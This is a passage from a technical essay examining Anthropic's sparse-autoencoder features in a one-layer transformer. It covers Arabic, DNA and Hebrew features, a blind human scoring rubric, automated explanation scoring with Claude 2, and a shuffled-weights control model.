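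The team tried such a search. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, they found Arabic script only once, in a neuron whose other examples were eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. They also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's, in case the 27 neurons somehow cancel out and leave a sharpened version of one of them. That neuron, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up a small part of its activity. The neuron's largest logit weights include many Russian and Korean tokens. Bricken and colleagues note that different languages rarely occur together, which makes them natural candidates for sharing a neuron.

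The other three features also have no good match among the neurons:

| Feature | Context | Correlation with proxy | What the most correlated neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | 0.74 | Several non-English languages |
| A/1/2937 | DNA | 0.80 | Mostly text other than DNA |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew | 0.55 | Several non-English languages (the same neuron as for Arabic) |
| A/1/2357 | Base64 | 0.38 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs |

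In his comment on the work of Bricken and colleagues, Nanda reports that in his replication about 4 per cent of features are well explained by a single neuron, another 4 per cent by between two and ten neurons, and the remaining 92 per cent are spread over many neurons. He found this surprising. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a feature for the word "God" that makes "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token. The neuron that contributes most to this feature fires mainly on non-English text, according to an automatically written summary.

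### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The DNA feature, A/1/2937, is the only one in A/1 for DNA. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. At lower activations the feature and the proxy often disagree, so the team read random examples to see which was right. In all but two of the disagreements, the text was DNA. Most involved sequences that the proxy is too strict to count, such as TGG AGT with its space. Another involved the string 5'-TCT, where the feature fires on the punctuation before the letters. That punctuation is not DNA, but it indicates that DNA will follow, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting what came next. The feature sometimes misses the first few tokens of a sequence. Its highest logit weights are all for combinations of nucleotides, such as AGT and GCC.

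Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the base64 feature's low correlation of 0.38 to a proxy that is too broad. The proxy gives each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64. If the hexadecimal string 3f9a consists of four tokens that each make up one in a thousand tokens of the dataset, its probability is 1 in 17 million as base64 and one in a trillion in general text, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 11. The model handles hexadecimal with a separate feature, A/1/3817, so the base64 feature's correlation falls when it correctly stays inactive on such strings. A/1 also has two other base64 features, one of which fires on single digits.

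The logit weights for base64 are less cleanly separated than those for Arabic. Arabic characters rarely appear outside Arabic text, but any run of English letters could appear in a base64 string. For example, the token "fr" is also a common abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to raise its probability only slightly. In the terms of Olah and colleagues, the real weights and the interference weights overlap, so a size cut-off cannot separate them.

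The Hebrew feature and its proxy disagree partly because the feature fires on spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text, which the proxy counts as non-Hebrew, and partly because another feature, A/1/1016, covers some of the Hebrew text. A/1/1016 fires on the byte that begins most Hebrew characters and predicts the bytes that complete them. As in the Arabic case, the Hebrew feature's logit weights have a separate hump of Hebrew characters. The team found no neuron with Hebrew among its strongest examples.

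A low correlation can therefore mean that the feature is poor, that the proxy is poor, or that several features share the context. The team had to read examples to find out which, and this relied on the judgement that the proxy was meant to replace.

### Weak activations

The main unexplained result is how the features behave when they activate weakly. Three quarters of the tokens that weakly activate the Arabic feature are not Arabic, and the Hebrew feature activates weakly on other text, especially other languages with their own scripts. Bricken and colleagues offer hypotheses but do not establish the cause.

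One possibility they raise is that a learned feature sits at a slight angle to the one they would ideally have found. Suppose the Arabic feature's encoder row overlaps slightly with the direction for another script, so that each unit of that script's activation adds 0.1 to the Arabic feature's sum. A strong activation of 8 then adds 0.8. If the encoder's constant is −0.5, the Arabic feature fires at 0.3 on text with no Arabic in it. A small misalignment would therefore cause many weak false positives and almost no strong ones, which matches the data.

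Training could also cause such misalignment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder allowed too few active features per token mixes correlated features because doing so improves its reconstruction, and that one allowed too many also mixes them. This explanation is only a conjecture for A/1, because the right number of active features for it is unknown.

The weak activations barely change the model's predictions, so they matter little when describing what the Arabic feature contributes. They matter more when a feature is used as a detector, because features are usually named for their strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. That feature comes from a later Anthropic dictionary for the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. The Arabic feature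 does far better, with four in five of its firings on the right script, but Arabic is also easier to detect because Unicode separates it from everything else. Most of what a language model represents has no such boundary.

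## Blind human scoring of a sample

To find out how interpretable an ordinary feature is, Bricken and colleagues had a single annotator, co-author Adam Jermyn, score a random sample of features and, for comparison, neurons. Jermyn was blinded, which presumably means he did not know whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron. He had written the scoring rubric with another co-author, Nick Turner.

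Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, or two or three per unit. The team divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 evenly spaced bands, then drew bands at random with equal probability. The paper's opening summary describes "a large random sample of features", but its account of the method says the number of scored samples was small because of the labour involved.

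### Why the annotator saw more than the top examples

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Bricken and colleagues consider relying on these passages a weakness of their earlier work, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples.

Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on French text, 6 on Korean and 4 on HTML. Its 20 strongest examples will probably all be French, and a reader will call it a French neuron. Examples with activations around 5 include Korean as well as French, and those around 3 also include HTML. Only someone who reads these weaker examples can see that the French interpretation is wrong.

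Drawing at random from all the tokens that activate a unit would cause the opposite problem. Most activations are weak, so the sample would contain few of the strong ones, which move the model's predictions most. Sampling the bands equally is a compromise that gives weak and strong activations the same attention, regardless of how many tokens fall in each band.

### The rubric

The annotator first forms a single interpretation of the unit from the tokens it makes more likely and examples from all of its intervals. He then gives the five ratings in the table below. The three columns on the right illustrate how an annotator might score intervals from two features, and the scores are not Jermyn's.

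| Rating | Points | Arabic feature, strongest interval | Arabic feature, weakest interval | PLOS ONE feature, strongest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fit of the highlighted, high-activation tokens | 0–5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fit of the tokens the unit makes more likely | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| If some of those tokens do not fit, a clear gap in effect size between them and the ones that do | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
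| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 0–14 | 14 | 10 | 13 |

The maximum ratings add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14. A 3 for the tokens made more likely means that all of them fit the interpretation, so the extra point for a gap does not apply. An annotator can reach 14 with either a 3 and no extra point or a 2 and the extra point.

Nearly every token in the Arabic feature's strongest interval fits, but only a quarter of the tokens in its weakest interval are Arabic, so the rating for token fit is much lower there.

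The other example, A/1/3949, fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that appears in citations such as pone.0082392, and predicts the full stop that comes next. Only the full stop has a large logit weight, and all the other tokens lie in the central hump of interference weights. A list of the feature's ten most promoted tokens would therefore contain one sensible entry and nine accidental ones. The extra point partly offsets what the feature loses for those nine.

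The logit weights are the same in every interval, and the wording of the rubric suggests that confidence and specificity also apply to the interpretation as a whole. If so, only the 5 points for token fit can change between intervals, and a weak interval in which no token fits could still score 9 if the feature does perfectly on everything else. Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" found features quite interpretable when they scored above 8, so a total above 8 does not guarantee that the tokens in that interval make sense.

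The rubric is also fairly lenient towards vague interpretations, since vagueness alone lowers the score by at most 3 points out of 14. An annotator could call neuron 489, the closest match to the Arabic feature, a detector of non-English text and give that interpretation 2 for confidence, 4 for token fit, 2 for the promoted tokens and 1 for specificity, for a total of 9.

### Features against neurons

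The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0. Bricken and colleagues interpret a 12 as indicating a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also explained the logit weights. A 0 means that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, reports the same comparison and describes the features' scores as "much higher".

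This is a very large gap, and the neurons' result is more striking because the rubric was lenient. Zero is the lowest possible score, so a median of 0 means at least half of the neuron scores were 0. Jermyn could have given many of those neurons some points for a loose label such as "non-English text", but he evidently did not.

The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence of how good the features are in absolute terms, because neurons are an easy baseline to beat. One early reader of the paper accepted that the features were far more interpretable than the neurons but was unsure how useful the interpretations were in themselves. A dictionary trained on a model that has learned nothing is a tougher baseline, and the team scored one with the same rubric.

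### Strong and weak activations

The interpretations fitted strong activation intervals better than weak ones. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, reports that many features were consistent over their whole activation range. Others were consistent over the top 60 per cent of the range, then quickly became harder to interpret as the activations got smaller.

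The top 60 per cent of the range covers activations above 40 per cent of the maximum, and far fewer than 60 per cent of the tokens may reach that level. If a feature's activations tail off exponentially and average about a quarter of the maximum, only about a fifth of the tokens on which it fires are in the top 60 per cent of the range, but they account for about half of its total activation. The interpretation would then be reliable for about half of what the feature contributes but unreliable for about four out of five of its firings.

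Bricken's first caveat about the results is of this kind: most activations are small and so fall in the less interpretable intervals. The reply is that most of a feature's effect comes from its higher activations. That holds for the Arabic feature, but the example above shows that it depends on the shape of the distribution. If the average activation were a tenth of the maximum instead of a quarter, the top 60 per cent of the range would hold only about 9 per cent of the total activation.

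Bricken and colleagues think the pattern could mean that the features are "not quite right", and they suggest the same slight misalignment as for the Arabic feature. The pattern also appeared in the dictionaries that Anthropic later trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where features became less specific as they fired more weakly.

### What share did the annotator find interpretable?

The paper reports median scores from the human scoring, but not the share of feature intervals that scored above the informal threshold of 8. If the median feature interval scored 12, at least half were above the threshold, so the true share could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. That would also be a share of intervals, not features, and one feature can have a strong interval that makes sense and a weak one that does not.

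Many readers will nevertheless have seen a specific figure, 70 per cent. Bronsdon writes in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity* that human raters found 70 per cent of the features "cleanly mapped to single concepts". The post appeared on the blog of Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Plushcap's summary of the post, *Monosemanticity*, repeats the figure.

Bronsdon's post is an unreliable account of the experiment. He writes that the features came from the residual stream in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a public OpenAI model, but Anthropic used the MLP activations of its own one-layer model. He gives the dictionary nearly 15,000 features, but also describes it as 16 times wider than a 512-dimensional input, which would make 8,192. A/1 has 4,096. He cites high agreement among raters, but the paper describes only one rater.

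No known primary source gives the 70 per cent figure. It does not appear in the paper's account of the human scoring or in the thesis that reprints that account. Someone may have estimated it from the paper's chart of the scores, or an author may have mentioned it elsewhere, so it is not necessarily wrong. The medians are compatible with 70 per cent, but also with 55 or 95 per cent. Even if the figure were right, it would apply only to the 3,636 live features, and 70 per cent of those is 62 per cent of the full dictionary.

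In his replication, Neel Nanda looked at the first eight features outside his rare cluster and judged that six seemed interpretable, though he says he did not study this rigorously. Six out of eight is 75 per cent, but with so few features the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 97 per cent. The rare cluster, which made up about 60 per cent of his dictionary, did not look interpretable to him, so the count suggests that roughly 30 per cent of all his entries were interpretable. This is weak evidence about A/1, which came from a different model and training procedure.

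### How far the sample can be trusted

The sample is large enough to support a statement about the typical feature. Its precision depends more on the number of features than on the 412 intervals, which are not independent because intervals from the same feature share an interpretation and most of their points. If half of the 162 units were features, a measured share of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The sample would be far too small for enumerative safety. Even if Jermyn had found all 81 features perfectly clear, the result would still be compatible with 3.6 per cent of the dictionary being uninterpretable, or about 130 of the live features.

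These margins account only for sampling error. The paper has no second rater, so nobody can tell how much Jermyn's own judgement affected the scores. Blinding should have stopped him from deliberately favouring features, but it may not have hidden which units were features. In the random passages used for the automated tests, features were inactive on an average of 88 per cent of tokens, compared with 54 per cent for neurons, so someone who had spent months with these dictionaries could probably often guess which units were features. Jermyn had also worked on the paper's analysis of how features split, so some of the features may have been familiar to him.

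A more basic problem is that the annotator uses the same evidence to form the interpretation and to check it. He reads the promoted tokens and the examples, thinks of an explanation that connects them, and then rates how well it fits them. People are good at finding such explanations. A stricter test would have him write down the interpretation, then predict whether the feature fires on passages he had not seen. Bricken and colleagues used held-out passages in their automated tests but not in the human one, where the main protections against a contrived explanation are the specificity rating and the samples from weaker intervals.

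The score also depends on how inventive the annotator is. Feature A/0/341, from the smallest dictionary, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. An annotator who describes it as "the word *the* in mathematics" would have to lower the score when it fires on "special" or "this". Bricken and colleagues noticed that it predicts mathematical noun phrases, and all three words can come before one. That description fits every example. The team says that some features made sense only after closer study, so a quick rating can be too low as well as too high.

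The rubric has no rating for sensitivity. Every example comes from a passage where the unit is active, so the annotator cannot see cases where the unit should fire but doesn't. For example, the Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", but this would not lower its score.

Finally, Jermyn's sample weights every feature equally. Features in A/1 differ in density by a factor of a thousand or more, so a few dense features could account for much of what is active on any one token. If those were the confusing ones, the activity on a typical token could be hard to interpret even if the typical feature was clear. Bricken mentions this possibility, but reports that on inspection the most active features seemed more interpretable than the random sample. This evidence is informal, but anyone can check it, because the online interface can sort the features at random, by maximum activation or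 by density.

Scoring the whole dictionary this way would take one annotator more than 3,300 hours, at five minutes for each of the roughly 40,000 activation intervals across its 3,636 live features. Bricken and colleagues used a language model for this instead.

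## Automated explanation and scoring of the whole dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 explain each live feature of A/1, then tested each explanation in two ways. Claude used it to predict how strongly the feature fires on new text and to guess which next tokens the feature makes more likely. The first test involved 540 predictions for each of 3,636 features, or nearly two million in total, whereas Jermyn scored 412 intervals by hand.

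### A method first used on neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. As the explainer, GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. As the simulator, it reads only this description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an Alignment Forum post that applied the method to combinations of neurons, gives the example explanation "the feature activates on legal terminology". Given the text "the lawyer went to the court", a simulator might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for everything else.

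The correlation was a substitute for a costlier test. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that the OpenAI team's gold standard was ablation scoring. This means overwriting a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, running the rest of the network, and measuring how far its output probabilities move. The team compared this with the shift when the neuron is held at its average value:

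score = 1 − (shift with predicted activations) / (shift with average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Ablation scoring took too much compute to use widely, and the team found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it.

Most neurons scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons are bound to score poorly because no short description fits them, so the team also searched for better units. They started from random directions in one layer and alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit its explanation. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with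 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that a layer can contain directions that are much easier to explain than its neurons. However, because the search optimized the score itself, a high score is not independent evidence that the model uses these directions.

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without using explanations, so the explanation score can be used to test them. Cunningham and colleagues did this and published the first five features from one of their dictionaries, which are stored in arbitrary order. These scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.55 was about the letter W, and the one that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object". The dictionary as a whole still scored higher than the alternatives they tried, so scores are more useful for comparing sets of units than for judging one set on its own.

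### From 49 examples to 540 predictions

Claude 2 sees 49 passages when it writes an explanation and 60 different ones when it makes predictions. Both sets mix four kinds of passage:

| Kind of passage | For the explanation | For the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| From the 12 other intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
| Random | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's strongest tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
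| Total | 49 | 60 |

To write the explanation, Claude also sees the tokens the feature makes most and least likely, a label for the interval each passage came from, and eight examples in which people explain other features and give their reasoning. The team converts all activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Claude is told to be brief. It is also told not to list particular tokens, since an explanation that did so could work as a lookup table of the words Claude had seen.

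Claude makes its predictions in a new session, where it has the explanation but not the passages used to write it. It gets the 60 new passages in random order, each nine tokens long, and fills in a predicted value after every token. The team then computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true values over all 540 tokens. This correlation uses only the ranks of the values, so the score depends on whether the predictions are in the right order, not on their size.

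Suppose the feature's true activations on nine tokens are 0 except for a 7 and a 9 next to each other. If Claude predicts 9 and 6 for these two tokens and 0 elsewhere, it has their order wrong, but the correlation is still 0.93. If it predicts 9 for the first and 0 for the second, the correlation drops to 0.55. Because most of the activations are 0, the score depends mostly on whether Claude identifies which tokens are active, and much less on how accurately it predicts their strength.

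Claude explained and predicted features significantly better than neurons. When it predicted the same number for every token, most often 0, the correlation was undefined, so the team scored it as zero.

The mix of passages makes this test harder than OpenAI's, which combined the passages that most strongly activate a unit with random ones. Random passages contain almost no activations of a rare feature, so OpenAI's version only requires the simulator to distinguish strong activation from no activation. The explanation "French text" would pass OpenAI's test for the earlier neuron that responds to French, Korean and HTML, but Anthropic's intervals include the Korean and HTML passages that this explanation gets wrong.

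The 20 passages that show the strongest tokens in other contexts test for a different kind of error. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" would cover every real case, so it would score well on a test made mostly of real cases. Anthropic's mix would also include up to 20 passages where "stop" appears but the feature does not fire, and Claude's score would drop for predicting activity there.

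### Guessing which tokens a feature promotes

For the second test, Claude used the same explanation to judge whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fired. Fifty were random, and the other 50 came roughly from ranks 10 to 60 among the tokens with the largest logit weights. The team excluded the top ten because Claude had seen them when it wrote the explanation. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Claude averaged 74 per cent for features and 58 per cent for neurons. The medians were 74 and 53 per cent, so the typical neuron was barely above chance and a minority of better ones pulled up the average.

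An accuracy of 74 per cent is lower than it may sound, because Claude could reach it by rejecting 98 per cent of the random tokens but recognising only half of the promoted ones. Some of the errors may come from the test itself. The PLOS ONE feature strongly promotes only the full stop, so the held-out tokens from its list would all be there by accident, and Claude would score about 50 per cent even with a perfect explanation. The test should suit features that promote a whole class of tokens, such as the one for Arabic script.

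The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that a feature's effects match its causes. Claude saw the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, so the explanation may describe those tokens as well as the texts on which the feature fires. Guessing the next 50 correctly shows that the promoted tokens resemble one another, but it doesn't strictly show that they match the feature's inputs. The 2026 study of a tiny language model, described earlier, found a feature whose promoted tokens did not match its inputs.

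### Importance scoring

The 60 test passages are very unlike ordinary text. At least half of them contain the feature's activations, while in the Pile the feature may fire once in 100,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues describe a principled correction for this, which they call importance scoring. Each token from a random passage has a weight of 1. Each token from an interval passage has the weight

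density of the feature × share of its firings that fall in that interval

and tokens from the out-of-context passages take the weight of the strongest interval. The team then recomputed the Spearman correlation with these weights.

For a feature with a density of 1 in 100,000, each token outside the random passages has a weight of at most 0.00001, so the 450 such tokens have a total weight of less than 0.005. The 90 tokens from the ten random passages have a total weight of 90. The random tokens therefore account for more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, and the feature almost certainly fires on none of them.

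This makes false positives extremely costly. Suppose an explanation identifies every token on which this feature fires, but also predicts activity on 1 per cent of all other tokens. In 10 million tokens of ordinary text the feature fires 100 times, and the explanation predicts about 100,100 firings, of which only one in a thousand is real. If we treat activations as simply on or off, the correlation for an explanation that misses nothing is

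√(share of predicted firings that are real × share of silent tokens correctly left at zero)

or √(0.001 × 0.99), which is about 0.03. The table compares this with a much narrower explanation, which finds only one firing in ten but never raises a false alarm. The middle column assumes that the feature is active on 90 of the 540 test tokens.

| Explanation | Correlation on the 540 test tokens | Correlation on ordinary text |
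|---|---|---|
| Finds every firing, with false alarms on 1% of other tokens | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Finds one firing in ten, with no false alarms | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The broad explanation is nearly perfect on the test passages, where the narrow one is poor, but on ordinary text the narrow one scores higher. To reach even 0.7 on ordinary text, the broad explanation would have to cut its false alarms to about one token in 100,000, which is about how often the feature fires. In the actual test, a single false alarm among the 90 random tokens has more than 200 times the weight of the other 450 tokens combined.

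When the team applied importance scoring, many features fell to scores very close to zero, while neurons changed relatively little. They suggest that neurons are less affected because they fire on more ordinary text, which gives an explanation something to get right as well as something to get wrong. (The earlier figure of 88 per cent for the random tokens on which features are silent is hard to reconcile with their densities. Even a feature that fires on one token in a thousand should be silent on 99.9 per cent of random tokens, so perhaps not all of the passages behind this figure were random.)

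Bricken and colleagues reject the near-zero scores as the true measure of their features. They object that the weighting lets an explanation score well by almost always predicting zero, which favours explanations of when a feature is inactive over explanations of when it fires. This objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether a feature has a meaning that a person could state. But an explanation used to find the feature's firings in ordinary text, for example to monitor a model for a dangerous feature, would need a high weighted score, and many of A/1's explanations don't have one.

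### Shortcuts in the pipeline

Rounding activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9 hides some weak ones. If the team scaled each feature to its maximum and rounded to the nearest number, any activation below about 6 per cent of the maximum would become 0. The interpretations fit weak activations least well, so rounding would raise scores slightly.

Claude also predicted activations for all 60 passages in one pass to save computation, though the paper notes that each passage would ideally have its own prompt. Claude never sees the true activations, but the batch may contain clues to them. Up to 50 of the 60 passages come from the feature's own activations or contain its strongest tokens, so if "pone" keeps turning up, Claude could guess that "pone" matters without using the explanation. The passages are also nine tokens long, the same length as the windows on the website, where the sampled token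 has four neighbours on each side. If the team used the same windows, the active token would often be in the middle, and the worked demonstrations could teach Claude to expect it there. Both cues would help with neurons too, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between features and neurons.

Finally, Claude sometimes failed to put its explanation between the two required tags, and the pipeline then passed on its whole chain of reasoning. This reasoning is longer than an explanation and can name specific words on which the feature fires. The failure affected 13 per cent of features and 19 per cent of neurons, so any advantage went mainly to the neurons. The team found no significant difference in score between the long explanations and the short ones.

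### High scores and inaccurate explanations

A few weeks before Anthropic published its paper, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and write a sentence around each. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered it.

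The neurons fired on only 64 per cent of the cases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50 per cent of the cases on which the neurons fired. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, the original score did not predict accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

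Huang and colleagues show how a partly wrong explanation can score well, using a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. OpenAI computed its score on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, so the error affects the score only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand mentions it, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that none of the five will.

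Anthropic's test would probably miss this error too. Its out-of-context passages contain the feature's strongest tokens in other settings, so they would catch the mistake about "stop", but they would include "2000" and not "2001". A high score in the A/1 review therefore means that a short description is enough to pick out the feature's firings from a mixture in which they are common, and to distinguish the right contexts for its strongest tokens. The score is weak evidence about similar words that the feature does not fire on, and no evidence about the feature's effects.

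In a separate causal test, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. A/1's features would not necessarily do as badly, since the Arabic feature did well in its ablation and pinning tests. But the automated review of the whole dictionary examined effects only through the logit weights.

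### Cheaper and stricter scoring

The simulation method is slow because it requires a predicted activation for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that because sparse features rarely fire, an explanation should mainly distinguish text that activates a feature from text that does not. In their detection test, a language model uses the explanation to judge whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Each test uses 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that do not, so guessing scores about 0.5.

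Using Llama 3.1 70B, a publicly available model, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the method. At these prices, fuzzing a dictionary the size of A/1 would cost about $28. (Simulating every feature in a layer on every token, in order to run the network on explanations alone, is a far more expensive project.)

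The cheaper tests, fuzzing and detection, do not seem to be worse than simulation. People rated explanations of 81 features on 700 passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With so few features, the differences between the three may be noise. Two other methods agreed less with people, at 0.34 and 0.32. One measures whether an explanation makes activating text easier for a language model to predict, and the other compares numerical representations of the explanation and the text. The comparison method costs about $50 per 100,000 features, which makes it useful for a first pass.

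Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, because each can miss problems that another catches. One explanation, about URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where marked links are easy to tell from marked non-links, but 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which parts of a URL activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right words but was too vague about the sentences they appear in.

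They also scored randomly assigned explanations as a control, which helps in interpreting absolute scores. These had a median of 0.51 on both tests, while the real explanations for a dictionary trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A median of 0.76 is about halfway between chance and a perfect score, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.67.

A feature can score low because the explainer described it badly. For one feature, an explanation based only on the strongest examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 on fuzzing. An explanation based on the whole activation range added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95. For another feature, the strongest examples showed descriptions of food, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. The explanation based on the whole range was about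 prepositions and articles, and scored 0.57. Anthropic's 49 passages include both the strongest examples and examples from across the range, which seems sensible, but each A/1 feature still had only one explanation, and a better one might have scored higher.

Some features are hard to describe by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, although the texts on which it fires have no simple pattern. They introduced intervention scoring for such features. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more likely a second language model finds the explanation after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. They compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, which is trivially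 easy to explain. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. Some of A/1's low-scoring features might also make sense by their outputs, although Claude did see the tokens they promote when it explained them.

Stricter tests need harder counterexamples, because a random passage rarely contains the same words as a feature's real examples and almost any explanation can reject it. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions, and they cite earlier findings that many current explanations cannot tell such features apart. A/1 has the same problem. "Arabic script" is a good explanation of A/1/3450, but it also fits A/1/3134, which covers the prefix "al-". The explanation could score well for both features against random English text. Tian and colleagues found a related gap with their sensitivity test, in which some features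 with high automated scores did not activate on most of the new passages written to match their examples.

Later researchers have also used these tests, often on samples of features. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes a way to train autoencoders on many layers with less compute, uses detection and fuzzing to compare its features with a baseline. It scores only 64 random features per autoencoder, which is enough to compare training methods but leaves almost every feature unexamined. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, attached a score to practically every live feature in A/1 for readers to check.

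All of these tests grade an explanation by how well it predicts a feature, so they favor the features that are easiest to describe. A feature that fires on one word wherever it appears can be explained by naming that word. Dictionary learning produced many such features from the shuffled-weights model, and their median score for predicted activations was higher than A/1's.

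## Comparison with a shuffled model and a second trained model

A feature that fires on Arabic script may reflect something the transformer learned, or it may come from the text or the dictionary-learning method. Arabic characters occur together in the Pile, so almost any network that processes the text will have different activations on Arabic passages. The autoencoder's L1 penalty also favours some descriptions over others, regardless of what the transformer learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a transformer with shuffled weights, where any sensible feature must come from the text or the method. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and checked whether its dictionary contained the same features.

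### The shuffled-weights model

The team built the shuffled model by randomly permuting the entries within each weight matrix of transformer A. Each matrix kept the same numbers, so differences between the two dictionaries should come from how training had arranged them.

The shuffled model cannot predict text, but its activations still carry information about the text. Each token still has a fixed, though scrambled, vector that enters the residual stream whenever the token occurs. The MLP block then produces roughly the same 512 activations each time, with some variation from what the attention block adds. An autoencoder can reconstruct these activations with few active features by devoting one feature to each common token. Bricken and colleagues found many such single-token features, for example for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary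 parts of several recognisable contexts, such as code and LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The team could not find interpretations of these features that made much sense.

They then scored the shuffled model's features in the same three ways as A/1's. When Claude guessed which tokens a feature promotes, its median accuracy was 50 per cent, which is chance, against 74 per cent for A/1. A/1's features also scored higher with human raters. But when Claude predicted activations from an explanation of the feature, the shuffled model's features had the higher median score.

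This happened because the shuffled model's features fall into two groups with very different scores. The team labelled a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its strongest interval. The shuffled model has more of these than A/1, and they are purer, firing on the same token even in their weakest intervals. An explanation that identifies the token can predict such a feature almost perfectly. Among the remaining features, A/1's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

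As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 per cent of the shuffled model's features are single-token features that score 0.9, the other 40 per cent score 0.2, and every feature in A/1 scores 0.6. The shuffled model's median score is then 0.9, well above A/1's, even though 40 per cent of the shuffled model's features make no sense.

The human scores fall into the same two groups, one at 0 and one well above it. The higher group still scored below A/1 because the shuffled model's promoted tokens are random. Under the rubric, a perfectly clean single-token feature with meaningless promoted tokens can score at most 11 of 14 points, and the median interval in A/1 scored 12.

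A high median for predicted activations is not evidence that a dictionary describes anything a model has learned. Bricken and colleagues conclude from the difference between the trained and shuffled models' features that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone. Their main evidence that the features belong to the model is the features' effects, which played no part in training the autoencoder.

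The chance result for promoted tokens adds less to this argument than it might seem to, because scrambled output weights promote a random set of tokens for any direction. The result confirms that sensible promoted tokens require a trained model, but it doesn't show that A/1's directions are the units the model uses. An entry that combined two of the model's units would also promote sensible tokens, because both of its parts do.

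### Randomised versions of larger models

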